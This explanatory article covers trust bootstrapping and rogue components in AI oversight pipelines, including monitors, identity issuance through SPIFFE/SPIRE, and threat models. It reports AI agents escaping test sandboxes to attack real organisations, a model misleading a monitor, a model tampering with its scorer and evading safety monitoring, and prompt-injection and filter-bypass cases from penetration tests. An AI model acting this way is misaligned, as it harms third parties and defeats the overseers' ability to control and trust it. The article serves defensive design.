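# Trust bootstrapping and rogue components in AI oversight pipelines

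## What an AI oversight pipeline is and what it must trust

An AI oversight pipeline is the chain of software and people that inspects, records, blocks or escalates what an AI agent does. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which is a structured request to write a file or run a command. An ordinary program around the model, called the runtime, reads the request and carries it out. Another program can intervene before the runtime does so. A monitor is any component that inspects or judges an agent's inputs, outputs or actions.

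The monitors in an AI oversight pipeline are software, so somebody has to start, name, connect and update them, and the other programs need a basis for treating them as genuine. Trust bootstrapping is the series of steps that establishes this basis for a newly started component. If these steps fail, the pipeline can end up with a rogue component, which is either one that acts as part of the pipeline without the operator's authorisation or an authorised one that somebody has subverted.

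Some of these pipelines are already large. OpenAI ran a monitor over its internal coding agents for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task), as SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal tests, and went to human safety and security teams. The monitor could not prevent an action because it ran only after the agent had acted.

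### A coding agent and its monitors

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to maintain its billing software. A developer asks the agent to fix a failing test and then deploy the new version to production. The agent runs on one of the company's servers, and the language model runs at an outside provider. The system has five other parts.

| Part | Receives | Decides | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Every request from the agent to the model, and every reply | Whether this agent may use this model, and how much | Requests to the provider, replies to the agent, the text of both to the guardrail |
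| Guardrail | The text of requests and replies | Whether the text breaks a rule or trips a classifier, for instance because it contains a password | The text, whole or with parts removed, or a refusal |
| Policy engine | Every tool call, with the name of the agent and the task | Whether to allow the call, refuse it or ask a person | A verdict, to the runtime that executes tools |
| Log store | A record of each request, verdict and action | Only whether to accept the record | Records and alerts, to the reviewer and to later investigators |
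| Human reviewer | Calls that the policy engine escalates, and alerts from the log store | Whether to approve, stop or investigate | An approval or refusal, to the policy engine |

To repair the test, the agent reads files, edits them and reruns the test, passing through the gateway, guardrail and policy engine dozens of times. The deployment is a single call, which waits for the reviewer.

Existing products contain most of these parts, and *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists several. The OpenHands agent has hooks, which are small programs that run at fixed points in its work and can block or log tool calls. GitHub Copilot has hooks that approve or deny tool calls, scan for secrets and write audit logs. GitLab applies "Allow", "Ask" and "Deny" rules to its own agents and to outside agents that connect through it. A company that assembles a pipeline can easily end up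 with parts from several vendors, each of which names and starts its parts differently.

The table leaves out a distinction that the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes between the policy engine, which decides, and the policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision. In the billing example the runtime is the enforcement point, so the verdict has to travel from one program to another, and a correct verdict is useless if something replaces it on the way. A single action may also need several verdicts. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes the prevailing arrangement as one in which network, identity, endpoint and data controls each authorise an action separately, on partial information. Tallam proposes replacing these with a single decision that could allow or deny a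 call, pause it, modify it, escalate it to a person or roll it back.

### Names, keys and starting points

An identity is a name that picks out one party, such as "the policy engine in production". Security engineers call a running program's identity a workload identity. Authentication checks that whoever uses a name is entitled to it. Programs usually authenticate with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The policy engine keeps its private key secret and signs each verdict with it. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the private key is infeasible. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer called a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. In mutual TLS, both ends of an encrypted connection prove their identities with certificates.

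Authorisation comes after authentication and determines what an identified party may do. The coding agent can authenticate successfully and still have no right to deploy. Integrity means that data or code is as its rightful author left it. A valid signature on a verdict shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the verdict was sensible.

The five parts in the table handle the agent's traffic, and other services configure them. One service gives the agent's server the address of the gateway, another sends new rules to the policy engine, and the certificate authority issues credentials to all of them. These services form the control plane. Whoever controls it can redirect or reconfigure every monitor at once, even though a tool call may never pass through it.

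Each of these checks rests on an earlier one. The runtime accepts the verdict because the certificate is valid, and it accepts the certificate because it holds the certificate authority's public key, which came with the software image that the server started from. That image must itself be verified. The chain of checks ends at a root of trust, which NIST's *roots of trust* entry defines as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". It may be a key, a device or a service. NIST's *Hardware root of trust* entry covers a narrower case, an inherently trusted combination of hardware and firmware that maintains the integrity of information. Checks that depend on a bad root cannot correct it, so designers try to have few roots and to know which they are.

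How all this should work for AI agents is unsettled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked what would count as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to make its logs tamper-proof. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. These questions also apply to monitors. One of the paper's proposed use cases, an agent that analyses security information and acts on it, is effectively a monitor.

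The word "attestation" needs a warning, because four different things go by it.

- Workload attestation checks facts about a running program, supplied by its platform, before giving it an identity. Booth and colleagues use the word this way when they discuss SPIRE, a program that issues identities to other programs.
- Remote attestation is a hardware-backed signed statement of which code a distant machine loaded.
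- A build attestation is a signed record of where, from what source and by which builder a software package was made; build provenance is the clearer name.
- In auditing, an attestation is a person's signed declaration that some control exists.

A vendor can truthfully call its guardrail "attested" when only one of these four senses applies. For example, an auditor's declaration that the company has a guardrail does not establish which code the guardrail is running today.

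### The reference monitor

The usual standard for judging such arrangements comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The study was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including people who could write their own programs. Anderson considered a malicious user with legitimate access the main danger, and proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

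Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that puts the idea into practice:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that its subjects can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs escape the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and verifiable.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, or that it is always invoked.

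Anderson then applied the requirements to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But when a program needed to read or write files, the operating system did the work with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself also failed the requirements for a checking mechanism. It had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and it was not safe from tampering, since testers had already broken into it several times.

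Researchers now apply the same idea to tool calls. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the cycle formally. When the system is in state *s* and the agent proposes a tool call *t*, the monitor holds the call and computes the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*). If the policy Π gives Π(*s′*) = Block, the monitor stops the call, the state stays *s*, and the agent receives an explanation. Otherwise the call runs and *s′* becomes the current state. Because the state carries over from call to call, a policy can permit an outside transmission before the agent has read customer data and forbid the same transmission afterward.

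Many companies also write rules into the agent's instructions, such as "never deploy without approval". Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Ring-0 by Default* that this kind of defence meets none of Anderson's requirements. The model may ignore the rule, text in a file that the agent reads can override it, and nobody can establish in advance what the model will do. The check has to sit outside the model. Li and colleagues add that even an outside check covers only the path it sits on, and a monitor that is itself a model still reads text written by the agent it judges.

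That last point makes the third requirement hard to meet. Li and colleagues give only partial credit for verifiability to a monitor whose correctness depends on a model, which would include the billing company's guardrail if it uses a learned classifier. Smaller monitors can do better. *Agenra* (2026), for example, checks tool calls with a compact core whose functions have machine-checked proofs. But Anderson's third requirement covers constant invocation as well as correct working. Even if a company cannot prove that its classifier recognises every dangerous text, it can still establish that every text reaches the classifier and that the classifier is the one it installed.

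### Three ways for the pipeline to fail

Anderson stated that the reference monitor concept presupposes positive identification of all users at all times and protected communication between them and the system. That assumption was tolerable when the monitor sat inside a single machine. Networks already worried the Air Force panel, because computers accepted one another's messages on what Anderson called the "questionable basis" that the other machine was reliable. An oversight pipeline is such a network, with its monitors spread over separate services. Pirch and colleagues still assume that the initial pairing between an agent and its peers is secure, because a successful impersonation would trivially break every later safeguard. This is reasonable for a study of what happens after pairing, but it means that those safeguards all depend on a step the study does not examine.

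If that assumption fails, a component can be inserted or impersonated. For example, a program the company never authorised could answer as the guardrail and approve everything it receives, or pose as the log store and accept every record without keeping any. The agent's server would still receive quick, well-formed replies, so nothing would look wrong.

When a pipeline breaks the rule that the monitor must always be invoked, a component has been skipped or misplaced. For example, one of the company's build scripts might call the model provider directly instead of going through the gateway. Components can also run in the wrong order. If text reaches the log store before the guardrail has removed the passwords, the passwords stay in the log. If another component modifies a tool call after the policy engine has approved it, the runtime executes a call that the policy engine never checked.

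When tamper-proofing fails, a genuine component is subverted. It still has the right name, a valid certificate and the right place in the chain, but somebody has changed its code, its rules or a library it depends on. The Anderson study also warned that nobody can guarantee that software maintained by a manufacturer contains no "trap door", a hidden way past the controls. It proposed gathering the security functions into a few modules and having people with security clearances write them in a secure environment.

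These failures can look the same to the developer, who sees the deployment go through without an alert, but they need different remedies. A certificate check can expose an impostor, but it doesn't address a route that bypasses the guardrail, and it makes a subverted guardrail look more trustworthy than it is. Some failures don't involve a rogue component or an attacker. In the case of the build script, every part may be genuine, and the cause may be a mistake by whoever set up the network.

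### Good verdicts and genuine verdicts

Trust bootstrapping addresses whether a verdict came from the right monitor and was about the right action, which is a separate question from whether the monitor judges well.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is evidence on the quality of the monitor's judgement. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a design for a monitor that runs on every event an agent sends or receives, argues that even such a monitor can misjudge an action. Whether the action is authorised often depends on where the data came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify in advance. *Agenra* adds that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that the policy lacks. Better credentials would not fix any of these problems, and a more accurate classifier would not help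 a company whose verdicts come from an impostor.

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, defines two related terms from systems engineering. Validation answers the question "did I build the right system?" and verification answers "did I build the system right?" Neither question covers whether the system now running is the one that was built and tested.

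The two questions overlap somewhat. *Agenra* describes a monitor that looks up addresses in a trusted directory. If somebody compromises the directory, the monitor can follow its rule exactly and still produce the wrong outcome, because the directory gave it a wrong address. For purposes of trust, the pipeline therefore includes the sources that its monitors consult.

The pipeline must also tie each verdict to the action that was reviewed. Suppose the reviewer approves the billing deployment and the agent edits one more file five minutes later. A genuine approval would now release code that the reviewer never saw. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a safeguard against this gap. The monitor treats the agent's account of its action as an unproven claim and compares it with facts held by the application. Even an action that has passed review cannot run without a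 fresh decision at the moment of execution.

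## Who could interfere with the monitors

A monitor can drop out of the pipeline because somebody configured a network badly, as with the build script that calls the model provider directly. Four kinds of party could also deliberately remove it or make it give false verdicts: an attacker outside the company, an insider, an agent hijacked through text it reads, and an agent that pursues an unwanted goal unprompted. They differ mainly in how much they can access before doing anything wrong.

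| Adversary | Can already reach | Still needs, to affect a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Public addresses, and public software that the company installs | A credential, or a way to get altered code into the pipeline |
| Insider | Internal systems, under a valid account | Permission to change a monitor, or a colleague's approval |
| Hijacked agent | The files, tools and credentials that the agent has for its task | Some overlap between those permissions and control of the monitor |
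| Agent with an unwanted goal | The same, with no outsider involved | The same overlap |

At the billing company, an outsider who wants a false approval from the policy engine must first steal a login or corrupt a supplier's software. An engineer who maintains the policy engine can just edit a rule. Whoever controls the coding agent can do the same if the company has given the agent's account write access to the folder where the policy engine keeps its rules.

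Hijacking is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one body of text. A sentence in a web page or a bug report can therefore act as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all of them put trusted and untrusted data into the same context. Commercial agents have the problem too. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger took over a coding agent by asking it to summarise a web page. Rehberger says the agent's safety classifier missed the attack because each step looked harmless.

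An agent with an unwanted goal has the same permissions as a hijacked one, but there is no hostile text for a guardrail to find. In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called this danger "sabotage risk", which it defined as the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report excluded threats in which people's harmful intentions play the central part, and argued that Anthropic's summer 2025 models posed no significant sabotage risk.

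### What an agent adds to the ordinary threat model

Anderson already considered a malicious user with a valid password, but Anderson's users did not maintain the operating system that was supposed to check them. A coding agent may well maintain its monitors. Suppose the billing company's guardrail becomes slow and a developer asks the coding agent to fix it. This ordinary work request gives the agent permission to edit the program that inspects its messages.

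The agent is also hard to distinguish from the software around it, because it works inside the company's network and its requests carry valid credentials. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had concluded by early April 2026 that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional methods of access control and monitoring. It now lists its own models "hacking out" of its systems among the risks its security staff must deal with, alongside the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In separate case studies, Anthropic looked at agents that interfered with the kind of material an investigator would depend on, by altering records, hiding a code change or mislabelling a transcript.

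Existing agents often don't firmly separate the part that acts from the part that checks. Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system in which the language model is an untrusted user and the runtime is the kernel, the core program that controls access to everything else. In all four agents they studied, the code that controls access to files runs at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who subverts the text-processing code can therefore reach the access check without crossing another barrier.

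In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) reviewed the code of OpenClaw, the best known of the four, as of February 2026. OpenClaw typically runs with all the privileges of the person who started it, and its main session runs outside any sandbox (an isolated computing environment) by default. It can also reach its own program files. Eykholt and colleagues conclude from this design that a hijacked OpenClaw could in theory switch off its own security features, but they do not report an attack that did so.

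### Agents outside their test environments

Most of the public evidence on agents overstepping their limits comes from tests of hacking ability. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. They then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for machine-learning models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) briefly recounts this incident and describes what Anthropic then found in its own records.

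Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Within a day of starting, it had found three incidents across six runs. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice machine to retrieve hidden data. They had internet access, despite being told in the prompt that they had none, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment they were using.

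The models attacked real organisations as a result. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it, and the model used credentials from one of those fifteen to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model compromised a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

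Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the count was incomplete. Although Anthropic had kept its transcripts, it needed two attempts to establish which of its tests had been connected to the internet. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as severe. Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

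The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw such behaviour much more often. In nine of its 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, its standard practice at the time, so the two rates do not measure the same thing.

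Milder cases came to light in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a token or fee that protected some data, and using URL shorteners to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and judged the real-world impact minimal.

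One of the forms was a tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, submitted the false tip on July 18. The police website marked it as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Most of the October cases surfaced in a review of old transcripts that began in July. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic published neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. Fortune notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September.

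None of these accounts describes an agent impersonating or altering a monitor. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight or conceal evidence in its four incidents. The closest case is the agent that used URL shorteners, a route that a restriction did not cover, much like the build script that goes around the gateway.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the models often had no monitor to tamper with. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards for the hacking tests to measure what the models could do. For most evaluations, it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the fact. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

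Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. A set of offline monitors, which read the model's written reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had argued that it was inside a simulation, and the monitor accepted this claim. The monitor was genuine and correctly placed, but it gave the wrong verdict because it trusted the reasoning of the model it was judging.

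Anthropic responded with both monitoring and isolation. It deployed a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to use sandboxes without internet access by default and to verify that configuration before every evaluation. It had already set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. After the October cases, it cut live internet access from all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new tools reliably catch such behaviour.

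### Two penetration tests

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research carried out two penetration tests, or authorised attempts to break into a system, on proprietary agent products. They wanted to know whether commercial development, with its stricter coding standards and formal reviews, produces safer agents than open-source projects do. They found weaknesses similar to those in open-source agents.

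One product was an assistant that diagnoses and repairs bugs reported on GitHub. When a repository's owner tags a bug report, one or more agents read the report and the code, a judging component picks the best diagnosis, and another stage can draft the repair. The testers had access to the source code and worked on a copy in an isolated environment. They considered two attackers: a contributor who could only read code and file reports, and an owner who could also change the code.

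A contributor's access was enough to interfere with the assistant. When a bug report contradicted the code, the assistant often relied on the report, so a false report could steer the repair it proposed. The testers could also hide instructions in the report that the assistant would read but a person viewing the formatted page would not see. The assistant's developers had treated the tag as the safeguard. They considered an owner who applied it to be "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", but the owner could not see in advance what those actions would be.

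The assistant also had a filter that checked each command against lists of permitted and forbidden patterns. Some permitted commands could do much more than their names suggested, and the testers used them to run their own code on the hosting platform. From there they reached internal storage that held copies of other customers' repositories.

The other product was a platform where users design and publish their own agents. Users could give agents custom tools, and the platform ran the tools' code on its own servers with few restrictions. When the testers asked an agent for code to open an outside connection, the model identified the code as possibly unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page let users run their tools without the model, which bypassed every safety measure that depended on it. The container where the code ran still held certificates and the addresses of internal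 services, and data from one user's session could persist into another's.

The most important finding for oversight is that the existing monitoring did not flag the attacks, because the activity came from trusted internal services rather than an outside address. Eykholt and colleagues call an agent that can be used this way a "controllable insider". In the terms of the table above, it gives an outsider who can only file a bug report an insider's reach. The developers had assumed that their existing cloud infrastructure, with its logs and anomaly detection, was secure enough because it had served other applications well. But the agents' internal steps were not always logged, so an investigator would have had little evidence of why an agent had misbehaved.

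The tests covered only two products and date from 2025, and the testers did not try to impersonate or disable a monitor. They did show that an attacker can use an agent freely while its checks are in place and working as designed.

### Who may change a monitor

If an agent can contribute code, the obvious precaution is to control who may change its monitors' code. Anthropic has published some relevant information. One of its risk reports has separate sections on monitoring the use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and on monitoring pull requests, the proposals through which changes enter a code base. In August, Anthropic added that it runs an automated review of infrastructure code changes before they merge, and that it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data.

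An automated review of this kind could catch an agent weakening a monitor, if the monitor's code counts as infrastructure. But the reviewing program is itself a monitor, and its code must sometimes change too. Anthropic did not specify in the August post which people or agents may approve changes to its monitors, or whether the reviewing program examines changes to itself. An outsider would need both facts to judge whether an agent could weaken its own supervision.

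### How much weight to give a hostile model

Security engineers disagree about how much of this work should treat the model itself as the opponent. Some put ordinary attackers and misconfiguration first. Eykholt and colleagues argue that many weaknesses in agents belong to classes long known in other computing systems. OpenClaw's record supports this view. Pirch and colleagues count over 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025, and report that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious add-ons in February 2026. Rehberger argues that the real boundary is isolation by the operating system and control of outbound traffic. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended.

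The other camp thinks a design must withstand a deliberately hostile model now. Its best evidence is an experiment that Anthropic described in August. The company trained a large model on 80 of its own training environments that had proved open to cheating. It then tested the model in simulations where another language model supplied the results of every tool call. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, tampered with the function that scored it, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to that degree in the same cybersecurity simulations. But flawed training environments are common enough to worry about, since Anthropic flagged more than 10% of those in its production mix during a month-long review in the spring.

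Anthropic's assessment has moved toward this view. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models were also reckless and biased toward interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. When it recreated one of the scenarios in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

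The evidence favours fixing misconfigurations first, because open network paths and excessive permissions caused most of the harm in these cases, and fixing them helps against all four adversaries. But this is not enough on its own, since the environment in the OpenAI incident was isolated and the models still found a way out that nobody knew existed.

In practice, the two camps differ most over whether a monitor may rely on what the agent writes about itself. An engineer who worries only about outside attackers might let a monitor accept the agent's explanation of an odd command. But Mythos 5 misled a monitor, and Anthropic found no sign that it was trying to, which is a reason not to rely on such explanations even if no model is hostile. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* proposes treating an agent's account as an unproven claim, which is therefore sensible on either view.

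### Keeping authority over monitors away from the agent

Both camps can accept the rule that no agent should hold authority over its own monitors. The rule limits what an agent can do whether it is honest, hijacked or hostile, so nobody needs to know which it is.

A coding agent often works with the access rights of the developer who gave it the task, and that developer may be entitled to change the guardrail. Eykholt and colleagues recommend deciding whether to allow each tool call based on its context, including the user, the repository, the sensitivity of the data and the current task. Under such a policy, the billing company's agent could edit the billing code but not the guardrail's code, even when the developer has rights to both. They also recommend mandatory access control, in which the operating system enforces limits on a program regardless of the instructions the program receives.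 This would address the fault that Pirch and colleagues found, because the check would run at a higher privilege level than the agent.

The monitor's keys need the same protection as its code. Anthropic asks external testers to keep the keys that give access to the model outside the environment where the model's tools run. The same reasoning applies to the key a policy engine uses to sign its verdicts, because an agent that could read that key could approve its own actions.

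Indirect authority is easier to overlook. An agent with no access to the guardrail's code might still maintain a library that the guardrail loads, the script that builds it, or the setting that holds its address. Any of these would let the agent change what the monitor does or whether traffic reaches it. The company therefore has to trace what each monitor depends on and prevent the agent from changing those parts too.

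Agents can still help maintain monitors. The coding agent can propose a repair to the slow guardrail, as long as somebody else approves it and a separate account deploys it. But the approval has to be a real check. The owner who tagged a bug report could not see the instructions hidden in it, and Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. An approver should see the exact change that will run, including anything a formatted view would hide.

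All of these measures assume that the pipeline can distinguish the agent from its monitors. If both run under one machine account, the operating system treats them as the same user and cannot give them different permissions.

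## How a monitor gets its first credential

Separate machine accounts let an operating system distinguish the billing company's guardrail from its coding agent. But the gateway may run on another server, where it cannot see those accounts, so the guardrail must get a credential that works over the network when it starts. It could log in to an identity service with a password, but somebody must deliver that password, and the delivery needs protection too. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) follows this regress through a typical company. A vault protects the database password, a token opens the vault, a build system delivers the token, and the build system logs in with another password. Engineers call the credential at the bottom of such a chain "secret zero".

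Such secrets tend to stay in use for years because changing them might break something. They are also usually bearer credentials, which work for any program that can read them. If the guardrail's password is in a setup file that the coding agent can read, the agent can impersonate the guardrail.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for workload identity. It assigns a program its name through workload attestation, so no secret has to be delivered to the program first. SPIRE is its reference implementation. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different identity protocol for AI agents, lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies that use SPIFFE in production.

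### From a machine to a certificate

A SPIRE server signs the certificates for one trust domain, typically a company or one of its environments. Each machine runs a SPIRE agent, a background program unrelated to AI agents.

An administrator begins by writing a registration entry. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, an entry contains a name (the SPIFFE ID), one or more selectors, which are facts that must be true of the program, and a parent ID, which here names the SPIRE agent that may hand out the identity. The guardrail's entry might look like this:

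| Field | Value for the guardrail |
|---|---|
| SPIFFE ID | `spiffe://billing.example/guardrail` |
| Selectors | Runs in the `oversight` section of the company's cluster, under the service account `guardrail`, from a container image with one particular digest |
| Parent ID | The SPIRE agent on the monitoring server |

A service account is an account for programs instead of people, and a digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how SPIRE uses such an entry on a machine rented from Amazon's cloud. For the guardrail, the steps would be:

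1. The SPIRE agent starts on the monitoring server and connects to the SPIRE server. It recognises the server by means of the bootstrap bundle, a file of public keys that somebody installed beforehand.
2. The SPIRE agent presents an identity document that Amazon issued to the machine. The SPIRE server asks Amazon whether the document is valid. This is node attestation.
3. The SPIRE server gives the SPIRE agent its own certificate and sends it the registration entries for that machine.
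4. The SPIRE agent requests a certificate for each entry, and the server signs them. The SPIRE agent keeps them ready.
5. The guardrail starts and requests its identity over a local channel, without presenting a password.
6. The SPIRE agent learns from the operating system which process made the request, then looks up that process's account, image and place in the cluster. This is workload attestation.
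7. The facts match the guardrail's entry, so the SPIRE agent hands over the guardrail's certificate and private key.

The local channel has no login. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) explains that this is deliberate, and that a SPIRE agent must therefore share a machine with the programs it serves. If the coding agent ran on the same machine, it could use the channel too, but it would receive only an identity whose selectors it matched.

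The selectors therefore need to match only the guardrail. If the guardrail's entry listed only a user account that many programs share, the coding agent might match it and receive the guardrail's certificate. A dedicated service account prevents this. An image digest is stricter, but somebody has to change the entry every time the company updates the guardrail.

It also helps to run monitors on different machines from the AI agents they watch. A SPIRE agent holds the certificates for every program on its machine, so an intruder who controls the machine could use any of them. The SPIRE server limits the damage by sending each SPIRE agent only the entries meant for it.

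### What the gateway verifies

When the gateway connects to the guardrail, they begin with a mutual TLS handshake. The guardrail sends its certificate and signs part of the exchange with its private key. The gateway checks that the certificate is in date and signed by an authority it trusts, and that the guardrail's signature matches the public key in the certificate. It then compares the certificate's SPIFFE ID with the one it expects. The guardrail checks the gateway in the same way before the gateway sends any text for inspection.

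An engineer could easily leave out the name check. Every registered program at the company, including the coding agent, has a certificate from the same authority. A gateway that accepted any valid certificate would keep out unregistered programs but would accept the coding agent as the guardrail.

The handshake covers only one connection. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) points out that proxies and load balancers often end one TLS connection and open another. If a load balancer does this in front of the guardrail, the gateway has authenticated the load balancer rather than the guardrail. The paper recommends that programs in such systems also authenticate individual messages, for example by signing them.

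One way of doing so is under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The method requires signatures on requests but makes them optional on replies, and a guardrail's verdict is a reply. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, Yaron Sheffer presented a fix for a related weakness that lets somebody copy a correctly signed reply and attach it to a different request. The fix puts a one-time number from the request into the signature on the reply, so an approval of harmless text could not pass as an approval of something else. A participant asked whether an attacker could strip an optional signature, and Sheffer replied that each deployment decides whether to require one. The billing company would therefore need to require signatures on replies.

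### What a one-hour certificate limits

SPIRE certificates last one hour by default, according to SecureW2's *Workload Identity*. If a thief copies the guardrail's key at 10:20 and the certificate expires at 11:00, the thief can impersonate the guardrail for 40 minutes. After that, the thief needs a new certificate, which SPIRE issues only to a program that runs on the right machine and matches the entry. A key found in last week's backup is useless because its certificate has expired. Kasselman and colleagues regard short lifetimes as an alternative to revocation, which requires the issuer to announce that a certificate is no longer valid.

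But 40 minutes is a long time for a guardrail that may check dozens of messages during a single repair. Programs also normally check a certificate only when they open a connection, so a connection opened at 10:59 can carry traffic after 11:00 unless the operator limits how long it stays open.

Expiry also does not remove an intruder who stays on the machine. If someone subverts the running guardrail without changing its account or image, the facts SPIRE checks still match, so it keeps renewing the certificate. The digest identifies the image the guardrail started from, and later changes in memory do not affect it.

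Short certificate lifetimes also make the monitors depend on the identity service, because genuine monitors lose their credentials if the SPIRE server is down for longer than the certificates last. *The Bottom Turtle* proposes two independent servers, either of which can serve every program. Its main practical warning is that a company may lose one of them and run on the other for six months without noticing. The documentation for the software that joins the two servers describes it as not yet ready for production, although SPIFFE reports that some sites use it in production.

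### Where the trust ends up

SPIRE removes the need to give the guardrail a password, but the company still has to trust whoever controls the identity server. Anyone with the server's signing keys can produce a certificate for any name in the trust domain, including a second "guardrail". *The Bottom Turtle* recommends replacing these keys every few days. If the company suspects somebody has stolen one server's keys, it can shut that server down and rebuild it while a second server keeps running.

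The company must also trust the platform that supplies the facts. On the monitoring server, the operating system and the cluster software supply them, while Amazon vouches for the machine. *The Bottom Turtle* says that relying on a cloud provider in this way makes "someone else's control plane your bottom turtle", meaning the real root of trust. Its alternative is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip with a private key that cannot leave it. The SPIRE server sends a challenge that only the right chip can decrypt, so a thief who copies the machine's whole disk still cannot impersonate it. The company then relies on the chip's manufacturer, or on a list of chip keys it collected itself. This check identifies the machine, but remote attestation is needed to establish what code it has loaded.

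Some machines have no platform that can verify their identity. For these, SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE* describes join tokens, which an administrator can use to admit a new SPIRE agent. A join token is another first secret, but it works only once.

Whoever writes the registration entries has as much power over names as the identity server does. *The Bottom Turtle* suggests keeping the entries as text files under version control, since they contain nothing secret. But anyone who can change those files can assign the guardrail's name to another program. The rule that agents must not have authority over their own monitors therefore applies to these files, and reviewers should treat a change to a selector as seriously as a change to the guardrail's code.

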